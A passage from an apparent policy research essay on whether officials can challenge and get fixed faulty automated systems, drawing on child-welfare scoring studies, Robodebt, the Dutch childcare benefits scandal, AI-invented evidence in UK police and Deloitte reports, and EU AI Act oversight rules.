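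The figure of two out of 207 would understate how often scores changed decisions, because only some of the teams could see a score. The researchers also found no significant association between higher scores and more investigations. That result is weak evidence on its own, because the estimate is so imprecise that the odds of investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 3 times the odds at a score of 1. The conversations are more convincing, because in them workers explain why they are keeping their decision.

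Eiermann and colleagues suggest that a familiar process, in which the team had to agree, discouraged deference to the score. Deciding before seeing the score probably did too, as experiments with other kinds of advice suggest. But a team that has just spent ten minutes reaching agreement also has a reason to explain away a score that would reopen the discussion.

### Whether the criticism went any further

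The workers' criticisms might have been useful to the county's human services department, which ran the tool, and to the university centre in Auckland, New Zealand, that had helped develop it. One worker said that if a family in which a child had died did not get a high score, there was a problem with the tool. A developer could check in an afternoon whether such families had received high scores. The developers could also compare the model's predictions for families in which parents drank with what later happened to those families, to test whether it overstated the risk from drinking.

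In the transcripts, workers override the tool and give colleagues their reasons, but there is no record of contestation. We can't tell from the study whether anyone passed these criticisms on, because the recordings cover only the meetings. The researchers also could not follow individual workers from one meeting to the next, so they could not see whether someone kept raising the same fault. The county has since updated the tool, but the study does not connect the updates to anything the workers said.

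Eiermann and colleagues also found no principled resistance to the tool, but staff had only recently started using it and knew that researchers would study the recordings. The researchers doubt that workers censored themselves much, because the workers chatted freely about their personal interests. That shows they were at ease with each other, but a worker who wanted the county to scrap the tool might still have preferred to say so off camera.

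### Two workers with the same out-of-date data

Interviews give a better view of what happens after someone reports a fault. *From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) reports interviews with 13 people in children's services about three tools, one in the United States and two in Britain. Five of them were not using their tool, because it was optional or their office had not yet launched it, so their answers were hypothetical.

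Nine people described combining the tool with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Five described ignoring the tool, and one described deferring to it. Some people were counted in more than one group. Snow identified five conditions that tended to separate the people who combined the tool with their own judgment from those who ignored it.

| Condition | People who combined the tool with their judgment | People who ignored it |
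|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the tool | Knew many of its data sources and what it measured | Often did not know where the data came from |
| View of human judgment | Saw its limits and biases | Thought it superior to the tool |
| Value of the tool | Thought it helped them work faster or miss less | Thought it added nothing |
| Chance to modify the tool | Several had given feedback or suggested improvements | Felt they had no influence |
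| Fit with expectations | The results mostly confirmed their views | Some results made no sense to them |

These are associations among a few people, and the cause could run either way, since someone who sees no value in a tool has little reason to learn how it works. Snow also doesn't recommend the last of the five conditions. She considers it a form of confirmation bias, because a tool that only confirms what a social worker thinks can't correct the social worker's mistakes.

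People who had taken the same course and used the same tool differed greatly in how well they understood it. Some of those who ignored the two AI tools believed that such tools could not use written observations, although both drew on case notes.

Two British workers responded differently to the same system, which flagged children using data such as school attendance. Both knew that the data were often out of date. One had visited a school to discuss a child flagged as high risk, and the school told her that the child had died. She said that she and her colleagues had repeatedly reported their frustrations, but she could not see anything changing, and she now ignored the system. The other had been invited to join a pilot to make the data more current, and she kept using the system. She also sent the names of flagged children to partner organisations two weeks before a meeting so that they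 could gather recent information.

The first worker's response is what Hirschman called exit. She knew enough to object and did, but gave up when nothing happened. The comparison can't prove that the invitation made the difference, because the two women may have differed in seniority, temperament or how badly the old data had embarrassed them. Still, they had the same tool with the same fault, and a course on AI literacy would not obviously have helped the first worker.

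Another worker's answers show why researchers should be careful with self-reports. She told Snow that the number of flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a hypothetical child whom the worker had met and had no concerns about, but for whom the system showed five flags, the worker said she would investigate immediately. Snow classes this as deference but notes that it could be caution, since five flags suggest serious danger.

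### What the file leaves out

Interviews can also reveal practices that logs don't record. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) examines an American agency that used an assessment called CANS to score children's needs. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, caseworkers often manipulated the scores to raise foster parents' pay, because good foster homes were scarce. Inexperienced caseworkers relied on the scores and assumed they were objective. A newcomer could therefore trust a score without being able to tell from the file that a colleague had changed it to keep a foster family.

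Many caseworkers leave within two years, about as long as it takes to become proficient. An agency with that much turnover will always have many staff who don't yet know which scores their colleagues distrust. When caseworkers manipulate a score instead of overriding it or raising an objection that someone has to answer, they may get one child a better home while making the data less reliable for everyone else.

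A caseworker's ability to question an algorithm's prediction may also depend on colleagues. In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) studied how Danish caseworkers see the use of AI in job placement, through a workshop with 35 caseworkers and interviews with five job-placement specialists. One subject was how caseworkers document cases together. If several people contribute to a file, a caseworker who doubts a prediction may be able to ask a colleague what an entry meant, which a model using the same entry can't do. The researchers collected caseworkers' views but did not test whether such conversations helped anyone reject wrong advice.

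### Who would answer a challenge in Amsterdam

An objection can change a system only if someone is able to answer it. In 2022, as part of their study of Amsterdam's camera cars, Alfrink and colleagues asked 17 of the city's civil servants who work with AI about this. Each first watched a two-minute film about an imaginary system that finds rubbish in the street. In the film, residents challenge the system's mistakes, talk to a city representative and get the system changed. The interviews were about challenges from residents, but many of the same people would have to deal with an official's objection.

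Several civil servants said the city usually receives complaints but often fails to act on them because responsibility is split between departments. A question about parking might go to a district office, then to parking enforcement, then to an officer on the street. Some development teams answer residents' emails themselves, although colleagues felt this should not be the teams' job. One person thought ten complaints about the same thing should make the city wonder whether something was wrong.

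People who answer questions and complaints about the system also need to understand it. The civil servants said this applied to staff on the city's central phone line, lawyers, heads of department and elected politicians. One described how colleagues had misread a measure called intersection over union, which compares the area a model marks in an image with the area it should have marked. A value of 0.8 means that the overlap is 80% of the two areas combined. Within the city administration, people called this 80% accuracy, which is a different measure. A lawyer who cited 80% accuracy in reply to a complaint would unintentionally mislead the complainant.

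Staff who review the output of the city's enforcement systems can report faults through a service management system connected to the one developers use, and the city can trace any changes that follow. This is the clearest example in these studies of a way for the people checking outputs to reach the people who can repair the system. Residents could not report faults there directly, and the interviews don't show how often staff used it or how quickly they got an answer.

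Contracts can stop agencies from correcting problems with AI systems. Amsterdam's tenders typically last three years, and civil servants said that if the city learned something new about responsible use mid-contract, it could not change the requirements until the next tender. If staff found a fault six months into such a contract, the city might have to wait two and a half years to fix it, unless the contract already allowed for a fix. Departments that buy a service may also not realise that it includes AI, and so set too few conditions on how the supplier uses AI.

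Money and staff were the other concern. One civil servant compared the likely workload to that of freedom of information requests, where the staff responsible were two years behind. Ten of the 17 interviewees worked in innovation and research, so the interviews are more informative about building AI systems than about dealing with the public. The interviewees were also responding to a film designed to promote contestability, which probably prompted them to think about the resources it would require.

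### Policy and office work

The evidence on office work comes from interviews, often with managers and specialists describing what other people do. None of these studies includes a recording of a policy team discussing an AI-written brief, like the recordings Douglas County made of its caseworkers.

For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and others in Britain between June and August 2025 to study how national AI policy reaches the councils that arrange support for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Participants described staff using ChatGPT secretly and pasting in confidential case notes. One said a council's traffic to ChatGPT came from more than a thousand users a month, though traffic alone can't show how many of them broke a rule.

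Participants blamed a lack of formal training and usable guidance. One called their organisation's policy "long winded", full of jargon and "buried somewhere". When staff use AI secretly, the council will not learn about a fault that several of them have each discovered alone.

Even when officials use AI openly, their concerns may go unanswered. One participant described councils as "at the mercy of vendors", who take feedback but don't necessarily act on it in time. Participants also rarely heard councils discuss error rates, complaints or near misses when assessing AI. If a council measures only hours saved, an official who doubts an AI tool's accuracy has little evidence to check that doubt against.

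The best example of someone catching an error is second-hand. A participant told the researchers about a social worker who used Copilot to summarise an assessment and, on reading the summary, found that it described something completely different. The participant said that if the social worker hadn't read it, the person assessed might not have received the right care plan. The social worker could catch the error because she had the assessment and knew what the summary should say. We don't know whether she reported it, or how many similar errors her colleagues missed.

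One participant said that parents' biggest fear was that support plans would all start to look the same. A plan could be accurate and still leave out what was particular about the child. A practitioner checking only that plan for false statements would miss the omission. Finding it would require comparing many plans or asking the parents.

Senior officials in Australia also reported hidden use. *GenAI opportunities and risks for the Australian public service*, by Dickinson, Hart and colleagues, draws on interviews with officials from 22 state, territory and federal agencies. Many said their organisations were cautious because of Robodebt, the country's failed automated debt scheme. They described most of their use of generative AI as deliberate experiments with clear goals and evaluations. Yet several knew of colleagues who used unauthorised tools, often on personal devices to get round restrictions.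 An evaluation of the approved tools would miss that use, and bans may have made it harder for those colleagues to ask for advice.

One interviewee thought that most of Robodebt's problems had been human and concluded that individuals must question what AI systems give them. This is reasonable advice for an official who can act on her doubts. When a senior leader gives it, it can also place the burden on people with less power to change the system, as Green and Elish warn.

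For the master's thesis *Navigating value tensions in the use of AI for policy preparation*, Mieras (2025) designed a prototype tool to encourage responsible use of AI and tested it with civil servants in the Netherlands. The policy professionals could imagine using AI responsibly only if someone supported them through every step. The ideal that everyone should be AI-literate and fully accountable did not fit the reality of their work, though they did not necessarily reject it. The prototype made some of them curious and others more hesitant, especially where it stressed the risks without making clear who was responsible for dealing with them.

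### Conditions that help or hinder objection

Time and access to other evidence are two of the working conditions that come up repeatedly across these studies. Shorey (2025) provides American evidence on both in *AI and Government Workers*, a report for the Roosevelt Institute think tank. Shorey drew on news reports, research, public documents and private discussions, so the report is better at identifying risks than at showing how common they are.

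One of its examples is Nevada, which was developing a tool to summarise hearings and recommend decisions in a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. Human reviewers would approve or override each recommendation. Shorey cites legal experts who warn that a system designed for speed can make reviewers feel they must hurry too.

Shorey also argues that automation can remove the evidence an official would need for an override. New Hampshire was exploring chatbots that would interview unemployment claimants and their former employers, then summarize the answers for a human reviewer. A reviewer who did the interviews herself might notice a claimant hesitate over a date, or ask a follow-up question. With only the chatbot's summary, she could still disagree but would have much less evidence for doing so.

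The table separates what the Douglas County recordings captured from what people reported or argued elsewhere.

| Condition | Observed in Douglas County | Reported or argued elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Teams spent about 12 minutes on the average referral | Amsterdam lacks staff to answer complaints; speed may put pressure on reviewers in Nevada |
| Access to other evidence | Teams cited the new report and family circumstances against the score | A British social worker caught a wrong summary of an assessment she was working on |
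| Professional standing | Teams could keep their own decision, and usually did | In Britain, the people responsible for oversight may lack the authority to act |
| Managers' reactions | One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score" | Dutch leaders were mostly concerned with avoiding risk |
| A known contact | For a related case, but not for faults in the tool | Amsterdam's reviewers can log faults; British councils depend on suppliers |
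| Feedback on what happened | None | One of Snow's workers gave up after seeing no response to her reports |

Finding a condition in several studies does not prove that it matters. When researchers ask about obstacles, people often mention time and training, whether or not those are the main ones. None of the studies compared similar offices that differed in only one condition. Even in Douglas County, where researchers watched teams use their time and evidence, they could not see how the same teams would have behaved with three minutes per family.

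Time, evidence and standing seem most useful for disagreeing about a case. The Douglas County teams had all three and freely disagreed with the score. Getting the tool repaired depends more on having someone to report faults to and getting a reply, and the recordings contain neither. An agency could test this cheaply by giving half of its teams a named contact in the unit that runs the model, who must answer every report within two weeks. It could then compare how many faults each group reported and how many of those were real.

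The agency would need that last figure because the conditions that let staff object to a score can also let a bad decision stand. One Douglas County team closed a referral about possible neglect despite a score of 19. A worker reasoned that the child did not seem malnourished, got soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually made it home from school. The team had the report and the authority to decide, but the transcripts don't show what happened to the child.

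## What inquiries found when objections were ignored

A public inquiry, unlike the Douglas County recordings, can trace a complaint from inbox to inbox over years. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the preface and overview of the commission's report.

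Robodebt, as it was popularly known, was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to recover welfare payments. A computer applied fixed arithmetic to tax records, without machine learning. Anyone who has had irregular work can understand what was wrong with it, so Robodebt shows what happens to objections when lack of technical knowledge isn't the obstacle.

### How averaging created debts

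Australian law bases most income support on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office often had only a total from each employer for a longer period. Robodebt's computer divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. Employers could give the whole financial year as the period, even for someone who had worked only part of it.

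Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. While on benefit, she correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which the computer spreads over 26 fortnights.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| What the computer assumed | $500 | $500 |
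| Benefit she received | None | Full |

Under a simplified rule that cuts benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the computer would calculate that she had been overpaid $200 in each of the last 13 fortnights. She would get a demand for $2,600, possibly with a 10% penalty, although she owed nothing.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and the department had occasionally used it before, usually with the recipient's agreement. Its officers had also compared tax and benefit records for years. Each year they picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases, looked at the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

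Robodebt was supposed to process about 867,000 discrepancies with as little staff involvement as possible. Recipients had to disprove the computer's figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If they did not reply, the department kept the averaged figure. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

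### Who objected, and to whom

Human Services ran the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. Officials in both departments had doubts about the scheme. The table draws on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), a chapter-by-chapter account of the Royal Commission's findings, and Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023).

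| When | Who objected | To whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at Social Services, who thought averaging conflicted with the law | Colleagues in their own department | Human Services went on developing the scheme |
| January 2015 | Andrew Whitecross, a manager at Social Services | His deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, who raised it with Human Services | Human Services took the word "averaging" out of the draft |
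| Early 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services | Her supervisor, a help desk, her directors and finally the head of the department | The head of the department did not engage with her concerns |
| December 2016 and July 2017 | The tax office, which supplied the data | Human Services | The data matching continued |
| 2018 | Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services | Her managers | An outside law firm agreed with her, but nobody acted on its advice |

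Human Services also had its own evidence. In 2014 its analysts compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand and found that just over 95% differed. That figure doesn't measure how large the differences were, but the department can't have believed that averaging was accurate.

The objections of January 2015 came closest to stopping the scheme before it started. A brief that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed in February still mentioned that the law would need to change. By March, Human Services had responded to Social Services' objection to averaging by leaving it out of the proposal for the Cabinet committee on spending, although the scheme would still use it. The proposal stated that the scheme needed no new legislation and would not change how the department assessed income. The committee approved it on 25 March.

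Nobody at Social Services checked properly whether the method had changed. The Royal Commission accepted that Wilson did not know averaging would go ahead, but concluded that she avoided asking too closely because Human Services was resisting her department's advice and the minister wanted the scheme. It also criticised Morrison for not asking why the legal problem had disappeared between February and March.

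Two years later, in January 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, began examining Robodebt and asked about its legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It reached the same conclusion about Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, for misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It found too little admissible evidence to refer either of them for prosecution.

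Wilson's case shows that the same official can speak up at one point and stay silent at another. She relayed the objection in 2015, when the scheme was only a proposal. By 2017 it was sending thousands of letters a week, and disclosing the old legal advice would have raised the question of why her department had let the scheme go ahead.

The anti-corruption investigators cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to them, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until September 2017. This is a reason for caution about motives, which the Commission often had to infer from emails and contested testimony. It doesn't overturn the Commission's account of how warnings went unanswered, because an official can fail to act on a warning without being corrupt.

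### Taylor's emails and the shelved advice

Colleen Taylor, a frontline official, noticed that the new process didn't collect the information she needed to establish whether a debt existed. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and the help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", and described this as being asked to commit fraud. She then raised her objection with her assistant director and director.

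On 25 January 2017, Campbell assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote to her the same day. According to Macdonald, Taylor was worried that others were misleading Campbell, and explained that there had been a "very dramatic change" in the previous 18 months. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns.

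Taylor understood the fault, described it clearly and reached the most senior official in the department, so a course in AI would not have improved her objection. Other staff gave up earlier. Macdonald notes that some of those who gave evidence anonymously felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left the public service, which Hirschman calls exit.

The department's lawyers had doubts as well. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, the deputy general counsel for programme advice and privacy, told the Royal Commission he had raised concerns in 2017. In January that year, while Campbell was away, an acting secretary had asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had the work stopped because it might expose the scheme's unlawfulness to the Ombudsman. It also found that the chief counsel, Annette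 Musolino, knew how weak the legal arguments were but never advised executives in writing to get an outside opinion, because she knew they did not want one. Musolino was another of the four people the anti-corruption investigators cleared.

People who appealed against their debts sometimes won, which should have been another warning. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging income was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal. It complied in that case but kept averaging everyone else's income, much as an agency might let a caseworker override one score without changing the model. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants had little chance of hearing about them.

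The Ombudsman could have stopped Robodebt but relied on what the departments told him. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed it over along with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report whenever anyone questioned the scheme.

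Kristin Lumley, at Social Services, had been worried about the law since early 2017. Her managers at first refused her request for outside legal advice, but in mid-2018 Allyson Essex, a branch manager who now shared her doubts, agreed to it. The law firm Clayton Utz sent draft advice in August that the department could not determine entitlement by averaging. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version. Lumley followed up in September, compiled a folder with a chronology of all the legal advice, and followed up again in December. The Royal Commission thought that Essex may have "dithered" because the advice would be so awkward for Campbell, who by then headed Social Services.

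Averaging ended only after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court. Government lawyers warned in March 2019 that the first recipient had a good case. Human Services took five months to seek an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The minister received that opinion five weeks later, and in November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

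Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to save $4.8 billion but cost taxpayers a net $565 million. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.75 billion. The mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme told the Royal Commission that their sons had died by suicide.

### The Palmen memo

On the same day as that Australian tribunal ruling, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands ruled for a parent whose childcare benefit the tax authority had stopped. The case was part of what became the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back sums that many could not pay.

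Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system used machine learning. From 2013, a model scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand without knowing why the model had selected them. For several years, one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this discriminatory and unlawful. The heaviest losses came from what officials did after the model selected an application. They stopped payments, demanded proof and, under a harsh reading of the law, could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small error.

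Sandra Palmen, a lawyer who coordinated technical and legal standards in the benefits department, wrote the best-known internal warning. It was about a fraud investigation called CAF-11 Hawaï, not the model. The investigation began with reports from municipal health services about a childminding agency, and the authority later stopped benefits for parents who used the agency. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned, traces what happened to her advice.

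In late 2016, a member of the department's management team asked Palmen to look into the file. Two days after the March 2017 court ruling, she wrote a memo advising the department to accept the parents' complaints and compensate them. One manager called the memo important but wanted a sentence changed. Palmen had written that she would have advised against the department's appeal if asked. The revised sentence read that the department could or should have made "a different choice".

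The management team discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March, the day after she sent it. The managers did act on it, although short accounts of the scandal suggest they ignored her. They set up a working group to improve how the department made decisions, but it didn't finish its process charts until more than a year later. Another working group opened talks with the parents' lawyer. The department would compensate parents only if they produced evidence. The lawyer wanted a single settlement for all of them and pointed out that demands for evidence had caused much of the trouble. The talks broke down in June.

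After that, the memo almost disappeared. It had no date, addressee, author's name or signature, and nobody sent it to the management team's secretary for filing, because away days had no formal papers. It surfaced again on 4 June 2019, when the state secretary responsible, Menno Snel, asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. The next day, one official asked a colleague not to circulate it or save it in the ministry's document system. The official later said this was to avoid confusing the reconstruction of where the memo had been. By the end of that week, a reference to the memo no longer appeared in the fact sheets for ministers.

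When a parliamentary inquiry asked for documents in 2020, Palmen sent the memo to the official who was collecting them. The official left it out because it had never reached the deputy director-general or anyone higher. Under that rule, an inquiry would learn less about objections that an organisation had kept from its leaders. The memo became public only because members of parliament spotted a reference to it in an old draft fact sheet and asked for it.

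Parliament's rapporteurs noted in *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (Tweede Kamer, 2022) that the Palmen memo had also never reached an advisory committee that criticised the harshness of the system but did not describe officials' conduct as reprehensible. They thought the memo would have made a difference there. A later state secretary agreed in *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022) that the department could have prevented much misery by doing more in March 2017. That is plausible for the Hawaï parents, but less certain for families in other investigations or those the risk model had picked out, because Palmen was writing about one file.

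### Invented facts in official documents

Officials noticed the fault early in both benefits scandals, but false content that generative AI puts into a document may go unnoticed inside government.

West Midlands Police in England recommended banning supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match against Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. Its case cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that Microsoft Copilot had invented. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first blamed the error on a Google search and denied that the force used AI, according to PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*. He repeated the denial to a parliamentary committee on 6 January 2026, then corrected it by letter.

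Outside pressure brought this to light. HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) records that the home secretary had asked the police inspectorate to examine the force's intelligence. Guildford learned of Copilot's role while the force was preparing its reply. Checking past fixtures would have exposed the error in minutes, so either nobody checked or the check was ineffective.

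Jacques (2026) reports in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* that the chief inspector concluded confirmation bias had influenced the recommendation. If officers already expected these supporters to cause trouble, an invented match at which the supporters had done so would have looked like further evidence. This resembles selective adherence, although a single case can't show that the same officers would have checked a claim that contradicted their expectations.

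Guildford has since left, and his temporary successor, Scott Green, accepted the inspectorate's findings in full, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. The force also switched off Copilot, which removes one source of invented matches but does not address confirmation bias. Guildford had first blamed a bad Google search, which would have been no better a reason for a ban. In August 2026 the police watchdog, IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff.

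Australia had a similar case in 2025. The consulting firm Deloitte had written a report for the employment department, for about A$440,000, on a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. It also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in one of the court cases that ended Robodebt. Deloitte repaid part of the fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the firm's use of a language model. The department maintained that the recommendations were unaffected.

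Rudge could spot the false book because he knew what his colleague had written. The department had accepted and published the report, so neither it nor Deloitte had looked up every source. Looking up sources takes more patience than expertise, so a junior official could do it.

### Where each response failed

The table sorts these events by the five steps between noticing a fault and correcting it.

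| Step that failed | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | West Midlands Police, 2025 | An invented match went into advice on a ban |
| Noticing | Deloitte's report, 2025 | The department published false references |
| Judging that it matters | Robodebt tribunal ruling, 2017 | Human Services treated a ruling on its method as a problem with one debt |
| Saying so | Human Services' chief counsel, 2017 | She did not put the legal risk to executives in writing |
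| Reaching someone with power | Clayton Utz advice, 2018 | It stayed with a branch manager as a draft |
| Reaching someone with power | Palmen's memo, 2017 | It reached her department's managers but not the ministry's leaders |
| Acting | Social Services' objections, 2015 | Human Services changed the wording and kept the method |
| Acting | Taylor's email, 2017 | The head of the department did not engage with it |

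AI literacy is most relevant to the cases in the first two rows. An officer who knew that Copilot can produce false information would have had a reason to check whether the football match took place. In the other six cases, somebody already understood the problem or had a document explaining it. Robodebt failed at four steps, so fixing any one of them might not have been enough. For example, if Essex had passed on the Clayton Utz advice, it would have gone to Campbell, who had not acted on Taylor's email.

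Some of these classifications are debatable. Palmen's managers had the power to settle with the parents, so her case could equally go under "acting". The chief counsel's entry depends on the Royal Commission's inference about what she knew and why she kept quiet.

### Objections that needed no inquiry

Inquiries can show how departments come to ignore objections but not how often they do, because governments hold inquiries after disasters. If Human Services had listened to objections in January 2015, few people would ever have heard of income averaging. Suppose officials raise 100 serious objections to automated systems and their departments act on 90. If two of the remaining ten lead to scandals, the inquiries will examine only those two and find that departments ignored both.

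Hindsight also distorts the inquiries' accounts, because investigators search the files for warnings that turned out to be right, and nobody counts the mistaken ones that reached the same managers. Taylor's email may have looked less remarkable in a busy inbox than it does in a report. That only partly excuses ignoring it, because by January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts.

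The same records describe an internal objection that worked. In May 2019 the director-general of the Dutch tax authority asked a team leader to review the Hawaï file. On the morning of 4 June the team leader told senior officials that the fraud investigation did not meet the authority's own standards and could not justify how it had treated the parents. The state secretary heard this the same day. He and his officials rewrote a nearly finished letter to parliament, and a week later he sent the new version and met some of the parents. The ministry also asked an advisory committee how much compensation to pay.

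Palmen had reached much the same practical conclusion two years earlier, and the result was a working group. The team leader's review was more detailed, but circumstances also favoured it. The head of the organisation had asked for it, another court ruling had gone against the authority in April, and parliament and the press were pushing for answers.

Staff have also stopped a system before anyone used it. In 2020 the team developing a tool to predict serious violence, in a national project led by West Midlands Police, found a coding error that had made the tool look far more accurate than it was. The team reported the error to the force's ethics committee, which rejected the tool, and the police never used it in operations. The team had a committee to report to and no past decisions to defend, whereas Campbell's department had thousands to defend by the time Taylor wrote to her.

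## What written rules require, and which conditions they leave out

Laws and official directives can require arrangements like the West Midlands ethics committee before anything goes wrong. These rules show what governments have promised, but agencies can break them or comply only on paper.

### The EU's softer duty to teach

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them at work. A benefits agency that buys a risk score is a deployer. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers every kind of AI system, including an analyst's drafting tool.

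Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened this requirement. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

The amendment's preamble says that a strict duty would burden employers, particularly small companies, but the softer wording also applies to large public bodies such as ministries and tax authorities. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, advises that the article requires no standard course or certificate. It still recommends that employers keep records of their training, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if someone is harmed. This gives agencies a reason to record who attended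 training, but not necessarily what they learned.

The change may matter less than it seems, because the old text did not define a "sufficient" level and few AI literacy tests are suitable for officials. The amendment also requires the European AI Board, which represents the member states, to recommend common objectives for literacy. These could include knowing when and how to escalate a fault.

### What Articles 14 and 26 give an overseer

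Two other articles concern human oversight, but only of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The caseworker's score would probably qualify, but the analyst's drafting tool probably would not, even if his brief affected a million pensioners. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging.

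Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output in any particular situation
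- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal because flawed advice misled even the AI-trained physicians. The power to override the system is more useful because a provider could not sell an agency a high-risk system that forces staff to accept its output. But the article does not require rejecting advice to be as easy as accepting it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, in this case the employing agencies, to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't define support, which could include time, access to a lawyer or a manager's backing. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an agency could argue that four minutes per case is enough time.

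The same article contains the strongest provision for acting on an objection. A deployer with reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay. This duty falls on the agency as a whole. Suppose the caseworker tells her team leader that the score penalises irregular shifts, and the team leader does nothing. A court might decide that the agency had reason to suspend the score, but Article 26 doesn't require the agency to give her a way to reach anyone who could suspend it.

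Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is short compared with the two years for which Palmen's memo was forgotten, and the logs do not have to include an official's reasons for disagreeing.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's report on human oversight of automated decision-making identifies common flawed assumptions about such oversight and proposes practical safeguards, according to a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons (*EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

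### Rules that have not started yet

Neither oversight article applies yet. The amendment kept their wording but postponed their start date for benefit scores and similar systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its stated reasons include delays in setting up national regulators and in writing the technical standards that detail how providers can comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

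Systems already in use have longer to comply. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), a high-risk system that enters service before December 2027 generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launches a scoring system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight rules apply. This could discourage repairs, because correcting a serious fault might count as a significant change and make the rules apply sooner.

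Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes to the Act are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. An official who needs the legal power to override such a system has the opposite reason to dislike the delay, because it postpones that power.

Until then, European data protection law offers some help by restricting decisions that seriously affect people if no human takes a real part in them. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on what that part should involve. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the person must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. To do that, the caseworker would have to read the file.

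### Canada's four levels

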